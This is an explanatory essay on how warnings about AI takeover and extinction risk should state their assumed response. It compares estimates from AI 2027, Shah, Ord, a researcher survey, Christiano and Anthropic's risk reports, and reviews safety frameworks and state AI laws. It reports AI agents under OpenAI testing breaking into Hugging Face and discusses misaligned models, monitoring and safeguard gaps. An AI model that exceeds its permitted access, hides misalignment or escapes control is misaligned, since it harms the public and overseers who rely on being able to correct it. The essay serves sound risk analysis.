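### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, branches into two endings when a fictional American company finds evidence that its best model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside researchers, switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

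Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the two endings of AI 2027 in different ways. They based the race ending on what seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending on what would be most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore a target-driven scenario, like the International Energy Agency's net zero pathway, rather than a conditional projection, and its good outcome is not evidence that slowing down would work. AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending, and the fact that there are two doesn't mean they are equally likely.

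### What "by default" means

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), the interviewer asked Shah, then a PhD student working on AI safety, how likely it was that "by default things go well", without extra intervention "by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80% to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he complained that it felt overconfident. He is often cited as an optimist for this estimate.

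The number then circulated with three different descriptions, as a commenter pointed out under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a post about the interview:

- things go well by default, without additional safety research "by us"
- AI systems will be safe without additional intervention
- even without additional intervention from current longtermists, advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing" against humans

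Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-run future, did much of the work on AI takeover in 2019. Shah replied that the last description was the best. It is also by far the narrowest, since it leaves out, for example, extinction that somebody causes by misusing AI and any permanent disaster that people survive. Shah added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

Shah's baseline is best described as leaving out one group's extra work and keeping everyone else's, which he relied on heavily. He told AI Impacts that AI would probably improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways first, and AI researchers would fix the cause instead of hiding the symptom. He also expected companies to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. *Why AI risk might be solved*, his own summary of the interview, gives seeing problems in advance as his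 main reason for optimism. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more.

Others use "by default" to exclude much more of the response. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, argues that disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)" if present methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. This default excludes the countermeasures no matter who would have taken them. Shah's default includes an AI researcher fixing a deceptive model without prompting from longtermists, but Karnofsky's excludes that fix if it is aimed at preventing takeover.

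Both claims could be true. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60% without specific countermeasures and 1% with them, and there is an 85% chance that ordinary AI researchers would take them unprompted. Disaster is then likely by default in Karnofsky's sense, at 60%, while things will probably go well by default in Shah's sense, because the risk is just under 10%. People who argue about whether AI is dangerous "by default" may be arguing about what AI companies will do on their own initiative.

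"Without additional intervention" also does not make clear whether longtermists stop work or continue at their 2019 level.

### Figures with no stated response

The largest set of expert estimates comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts published in January 2024. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The question did not mention what governments, companies or safety researchers would do. Grace and colleagues did state an assumption when they asked for the date of human-level AI, telling respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

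A respondent who takes "probability" in its ordinary sense will account for whatever response to the risk seems likely. Some may instead have imagined AI development continuing unchecked, and nobody can tell how many. The median would then summarise answers to different questions. It also changed considerably with the wording. It rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

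The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats loss of control as a serious possibility and says that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. It gives no figure for that likelihood, so there is no estimate that could depend on an assumption about the response.

#### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

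That opening does not specify the response, but Christiano did within days, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that significantly slowed them down. The 10% is therefore an expected-response figure, because it already allows for some chance of precautions. He gave no exact number for the higher, no-action risk.

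EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that Christiano put the risk of AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. This doesn't tell us what he meant by "high" in the lecture, where he may have been giving his overall forecast.

Press reports did not always include the warnings' conditions. EconoTimes stated the condition on the 50% figure in its headline. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives the figure without an assumed response, which is reasonable for a forecast. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, called the lectures a "three-year alarm bell". The subheading in Wells says AI will "probably kill most of us", but the lecture's opening said only that many people would be reasonably likely to die if a takeover happened.

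Even "the current trajectory", a phrase Christiano used, includes a response to risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. A projection from November that assumes existing conditions continue therefore includes the companies' response to those incidents.

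### Which figures can be compared

| Warning | Hazard | Period | Figure | Assumed response | Explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | AI takeover | No date | More likely than not | Companies race and take only basic steps against takeover | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction | Once somebody builds superintelligence | Near certain | Nobody prevents it, and methods stay much the same | Yes |
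| Ord, 2020 | All existential risks | 100 years | 1 in 6 | What people will probably do | Yes |
| Ord, 2020 | All existential risks | 100 years | About 1 in 3 | People mostly ignore the risks | Yes, but loosely defined |
| Ord, 2020 | AI only | 100 years | 1 in 10 | What people will probably do | Yes, as part of the 1 in 6 |
| Shah, 2019 | Extinction by AI working against humans | No date | About 10% | Longtermists do nothing extra, but AI researchers fix problems | Yes, in the summary |
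| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Extinction | By 2030 | None | One ending with a slowdown and one without | Yes |
| Survey, 2024 | Extinction or similar | No date | Median 5% | Each respondent decides | No |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | "High" | Unclear | Not in the opening |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% | What developers will probably do | Yes, by contrast |
| Christiano, in the press | AI takeover | 3 years | Near 50% | Companies take no proactive steps | Yes |
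| International report, 2026 | Loss of control | No date | None | None | Does not apply |

Three of these figures are about 10%, but they differ in almost every other way. Ord's covers a century, Christiano's covers a year, and Shah's leaves out the extra efforts of one group. Averaging them would not give the probability of any particular event.

The two most comparable estimates are probably Ord's one in ten for AI and the median from a version of the survey question about the next hundred years, which was again 5%. They cover similar hazards over the same period. Ord's figure takes the expected response into account, and most survey respondents' answers presumably do too. The remaining gap could well reflect a real disagreement about AI.

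Comparing two figures from the same person is safer, but only if they differ in one respect. Christiano's 10% and 50% differ in both the period and the assumed response. If the risk stayed constant, 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, and 50% over three years would mean about 21% a year. Leaving out proactive steps would then roughly double the yearly risk. But someone who expects AI to improve quickly wouldn't expect a constant risk, so some of the difference may come from the later years being more dangerous.

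The 10% also has a different baseline from another number in the interview. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow", whereas the 10% does not assume that there is no slowdown. Dividing 10% by one third, to get a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists, therefore mixes two baselines. If slowing down is likely, the overall chance of superintelligence is below one in three, so the chance of takeover once it exists is above 30%, at least if takeover requires superintelligence.

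### Risk before and after safeguards

When AI companies assess the risk of a particular model, they can test it with and without its safeguards. General warnings usually can't include such a test. In its *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023, OpenAI planned to score each model from low to critical on several dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower.

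Both scores mattered because safeguards can fail in different ways. Suppose a model scores high for biological weapons, and a filter that blocks dangerous questions lowers the score to medium. The relevant risk is medium for customers who use the model through the filter, but it is still high for a thief who copies the model and gets it without the filter. OpenAI therefore tied its requirements for protecting models from theft to the score before safeguards.

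In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scheme with one that sets two capability thresholds, high and critical. Once a model reaches either threshold, OpenAI must produce a separate report on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI still assesses the hazard apart from the response, but it no longer scores both on one scale. Readers therefore learn that OpenAI considers the safeguards sufficient without learning how much of the risk they remove.

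The revision also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. An estimate of risk after safeguards therefore depends partly on what OpenAI's competitors do.

#### Anthropic's "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates the hazard from the response by dividing its argument about misalignment into claims about capability, goals and safeguards. The capability claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. One of the claims about goals is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and is unknown to Anthropic. The other two claims concern safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic thinks these are likely to prevent a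 catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is hidden and pervasive.

Anthropic rates the overall risk in words instead of numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 trial run of this kind of report, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating had risen to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Readers can't tell from the words alone whether the models became more dangerous, the safeguards became weaker or Anthropic became more cautious.

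The same post describes how a rating that relies on safeguards can go wrong. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that it did not notice at the time. It then changed its past rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. Anyone who had read the earlier rating as the risk after safeguards had assumed more protection than there was.

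In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

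The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

If an AI model's risk is low because its capability is limited, the risk before safeguards is not much higher than the risk after them. The low risk is then poor evidence that the safeguards work. Similarly, a town that stays dry because the sea is low may flood when the sea rises, even though nobody has touched its dyke. A more capable model could raise the risk both before and after safeguards without any company weakening its precautions.

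That change may not be far off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's "low" rating also doesn't cover every danger from AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to Anthropic's report, lists three threats that the report assesses (misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons) and notes that the list is not exhaustive. The rating applies to models that existed in July 2026, while Christiano's 10% applies mostly to systems that companies might build by November 2027, so someone could consistently accept both.

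## Which baseline an AI risk warning should state

A public warning about AI should give at least two figures: the risk its author expects after allowing for what people will probably do, and the risk if named people take no further steps. Readers need the first to judge the overall danger, and those deciding whether to act also need the second to see what acting would change. Both figures are harder to state for AI than for floods or budgets, mostly because the developers who create the danger are also the main people responding to it.

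### Developers write much of the response

People who build dykes against coastal floods do not cause the storms, but AI developers build the dangerous systems and also do most of the work of making them safe. Governments have largely accepted this arrangement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 trusts developers to design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise. Officials then check the developers' claims.

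The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it then applies. A developer that doesn't follow its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

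The law therefore doesn't fix the amount of protection. If a developer promises outside testing before every release and drops the promise in March, protection is weaker in April even though the law hasn't changed. An analyst who assumes only that current law continues still has to decide which version of each framework applies.

Competition can also both raise the risk and weaken the response. In an invented example, there is an even chance that developers race. If they do, the risk without good safeguards is 60%, and the chance that they adopt good safeguards is 30%. If they don't, those figures are 20% and 90%. If good safeguards remove the whole risk, the overall risk is 22%. Using the averages, a 40% risk and a 60% chance of safeguards, would give only 16%.

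AI may also change faster than the law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some other kinds of harm and deception also count. It had been in force for little more than six months. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

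### AI laws and safeguards in December 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | First baseline to include it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Current law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Current law, from 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, starts in 2027 | Current law, from 2027 |
| Developers' safety frameworks | In use, but developers can change them | Current policy |
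| Federal AI bills | Not enacted | Stated policy, at most |
| A "kill switch" rule in New York | An idea the governor has raised | Expected response |

SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that developers would have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believed people were in imminent danger. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is similar but allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois law's requirement for annual independent audits begins in 2028, so a current-law projection should include the audits only from that year.

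New York's RAISE Act shows why an analyst should read the final text of a law. The bill that the state senate passed would have barred developers from releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that the governor asked for amendments before agreeing to sign. The replacement text from the New York State Legislature repeals the original article and relies on publication, reporting and registration instead of the ban. A projection based on the earlier bill would have included a safeguard that never took effect.

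A law also needs people to enforce it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did not announce the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office until September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

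The list needs a date because it changes quickly. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed several more AI laws and a requirement that companies selling synthetic genes check their customers and orders, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the state's framework for independent AI audits, which a list from August would also omit.

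Some of these measures could also disappear. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a contract alone could weaken it. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws, but that Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

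A stated-policy baseline is unusually hard to define for AI in the United States because governments have stated opposite intentions. New York's governor plans to make AI regulation a key topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). In late September, leading AI executives met the president and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, WilmerHale reports. An analyst would have to say whose plans the projection follows.

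### Four possible answers

A projection with no further action assumes that safeguards stay as they are while models improve. A government can use it to see how much harm a response might prevent, and nobody has to guess what politicians will do. But "no action" has no obvious meaning for AI. If developers did nothing more, they would stop training new models and much of the danger would never arise, just as federal debt would vanish if Congress stopped voting for spending. The forecaster therefore has to assume that companies keep improving their models while their safety teams make no progress. That may be so unlikely that readers learn little about the world they live in.

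Current policy differs from no further action because existing rules can call for new safeguards. For example, a developer's framework may commit it to stricter security once a model passes some level of capability. A current-policy baseline assumes that the developer keeps this commitment, while a no-further-action baseline assumes that future models get only today's safeguards. Central banks face the same choice in their projections, where they can assume that the interest rate stays constant or that they keep setting it in the same way.

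Anyone can check a current-policy baseline, because statutes are public and SB 53 obliges the largest developers to publish their frameworks. But a complete list of rules doesn't show how much protection they give, particularly when they mostly require developers to describe their own precautions. A developer can also make the list out of date within a month. A current-policy baseline is useful for comparing bills, which is why Congress wants a fixed one, but it is a weak guide to a danger that may be ten years away.

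Someone who asks "how worried should I be?" needs an expected-response figure, because only that baseline allows a fair comparison with ordinary risks, such as house fires, whose observed rates already reflect what people do about them. For AI, the figure depends heavily on guesses about how a few companies and governments will act. Lars Svensson argued that a central bank should forecast its own decisions because it knows its intentions better than anyone else. AI developers know their own intentions too, but a developer that predicts it will behave carefully is also advertising its products. Outsiders have less reason to flatter the company, but they also know less about it.

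Publishing two or more figures together serves readers with different purposes and shows how much of the author's confidence depends on other people acting. However, people may quote whichever figure suits them, or mistake the gap for a change of mind, as some commentators did with Neil Ferguson's Covid estimates. An author can make both less likely by putting the figures in one sentence and varying only the assumed response. Publishing multiple figures still seems the best of the four answers for a public warning, with the expected-response figure first because most readers will take the first number as a forecast.

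### Whether the response will come in time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

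If they are right, harms that spread as organisations adopt AI, such as large-scale job losses, should arrive gradually. People would have more time to notice and respond, which raises the expected response. But regulators and hospitals may be as slow to protect people as to adopt AI. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform to cope, and that society's resilience to AI's harms is the most neglected defence.

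Their argument also applies less well to harms that don't depend on adoption. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had to reorganise its business around them first. An AI system that escaped control inside its developer's own computers would probably avoid most of the same delays.

The opposite worry is that a response will come too late. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, but collecting it takes time. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state's first annual report on safety incidents is not due until 2028. By then more than a third of the three years in Paul Christiano's November warning will have passed. Officials will hear about individual incidents sooner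 but may need another law before they can do much about them.

The invented case with the 40% and 8.5% figures shows how much this dispute matters. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 80% without a response and 10% with one. Suppose that only a timely response counts:

| View of the response | Chance of a timely response to a real danger | Risk with no action | Expected risk |
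|---|---|---|---|
| Harms spread slowly and institutions keep up | 90% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Harms spread slowly, but so does the response | 60% | 40% | 19% |
| Capabilities outrun the response | 30% | 40% | 29.5% |

Two people could agree on the no-action figure of 40% and still differ by a factor of more than three in the risk they expect. A response may also come too late to help much. If there is a 90% chance of a response that lowers the risk only from 80% to 50%, the expected risk is 26.5%. An author should therefore state both how likely a response is and how much it would reduce the risk.

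Some of the evidence in this debate concerns whether the danger is real, rather than how people will respond to it. Kapoor and colleagues also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Someone who found this reassuring might cut the chance that the danger is real from 50% to 20%. The no-action risk would then fall from 40% to 16%, and the expected risk to 3.4%. But a reader who merely expects governments to act quickly has no reason to lower the no-action risk.

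### Matching the figure to the decision

A legislator considering a bill needs to know the risk with and without it, assuming everyone else responds as they otherwise would. Suppose the risk from a real danger is 40% if nobody responds and 5% if everybody does, and the bill would raise the chance of a timely response from 90% to 95%. The bill would then lower the expected risk from 8.5% to 6.75%, a reduction of 1.75 percentage points. A campaigner who credited the bill with the full 35-point difference between nobody responding and everybody responding would overstate its effect by a factor of 20.

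| Purpose | What to compare or use | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on one measure | Expected risk without it and with it | 8.5% and 6.75% |
| Seeing what all responses could achieve | No response and a certain response | 40% and 5% |
| Planning for harm | Expected risk, and how catastrophes could still happen | 8.5%, with just over half despite a response |
| Judging the overall danger | Expected risk | 8.5% |

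The legislator could use current policy as the baseline instead, especially if several bills need a common standard that nobody can adjust. The result shows what the bill would add to existing rules, but it may credit the bill with things developers would have done without it.

An emergency planner would budget using the expected risk but should also ask what a catastrophe would probably look like. In the invented case, people respond to the danger in 45 of the 85 catastrophes, and the response fails. A plan that assumes catastrophe follows only from complete neglect would miss more than half of them. The planner may also want to know what happens if present safeguards weaken, since that would be worse than no further action.

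### A form of words

An author could use this wording, replacing the words in italics:

> Allowing for the responses we expect, we estimate a *figure* chance of *hazard* by *date*. If *named people* took no further *kind of step* after *date of the policy snapshot*, whatever they learned, we would put the risk at *figure*. In that case, everyone else would *respond normally, or not at all*. The second figure includes *these measures* and excludes *those*. We put the chance that these people would take no such step at *figure*. We would change our estimates if *these events* happened.

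The words "whatever they learned" make clear that the author is supposing that nobody acts. Looking only at the cases where nobody acts is a different calculation, which in the invented example would give 8% instead of 40%.

The same problem affects the probability that nobody acts. A reader who multiplied the 40% by the 50% chance of no action would get 20%, more than twice the right answer, leaving aside catastrophes that happen despite a response. When people are more likely to respond to a real danger than to a false alarm, the author should give the chance of a response in each case.

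Take an invented warning of a familiar kind: "Unless we act now, there is a serious risk that AI will escape human control." The author does not specify who "we" are, what counts as acting or when control might be lost. With the figures from the example, the warning could become:

> Allowing for the responses we expect, we estimate an 8.5% chance that AI systems will permanently take control from humanity by the end of 2036. We would put the risk at 40% if developers kept building more capable models but they, governments and everyone else left safeguards as they were on 5 December 2026, whatever they learned. The 40% includes the effects of California's SB 53 and the safeguards that developers were already using, but not those of the New York and Illinois laws that start in 2027 or any stronger safeguards that developers have promised for later models. We think there is an even chance that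 present methods of control will fail on much more capable models. We think there is a 90% chance that people will respond in time if those methods are going to fail, and a 10% chance that they will respond if the methods are not, so the overall chance that nobody responds is 50%. We would raise the 8.5% if developers weakened their frameworks or Congress overrode the state laws. We would lower both figures if present methods kept working on models that could do most AI research by themselves.

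This is too long for a headline. A short version could be "9% if people respond as we expect, 40% if safeguards stay as they are", with the rest underneath. A critic can disagree with something specific, such as the 90%, and work out what difference it makes. Even if nobody had lost control of anything by 2036, people could then check parts of the warning, including whether safeguards had changed and whether the old methods still worked.

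### False precision

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI takeover to within half a percentage point, so "8.5%" looks more exact than it is. The decimal helps readers follow the arithmetic, but in a real warning "roughly 10%" would be better, and a range better still. If the chance of a timely response to a real danger could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, with everything else unchanged, the expected risk runs from about 7% to 19%. Uncertainty about the hazard itself would widen this range further.

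Authors who are unsure of their numbers can round them, but they should still state their assumptions. Someone who warns of a "serious risk" has also assumed something about the response, and readers have to guess what. An author who doesn't trust any number can still name the actors, the measures and the date, which provide most of the benefit of stating a baseline. For example, the author could write that catastrophe is "likely if developers add no safeguards, but unlikely given what we expect them to do".

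### Urgency

People who want governments to act may worry that 8.5% sounds much less urgent than 40%. That is a good reason to print the 40% beside it and state that the lower figure depends on people doing the work needed to reduce the risk.

The lower figure is also worrying. An 8.5% risk over ten years is about 0.9% a year if the yearly risk is constant, which is close to the 1% yearly chance of failure for the invented dam whose owner had stopped all maintenance. Few people would choose to live below that dam. Christiano had already allowed for some precautions in his figure of about 10% for the next year, which still made headlines.

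Giving only the 40% figure might win more attention at first, but if people respond and the predicted harm doesn't occur, opponents can present it as a failed prediction, as President Trump did with the highest climate scenario. An author who published both figures beforehand can point to the one that assumed a response.
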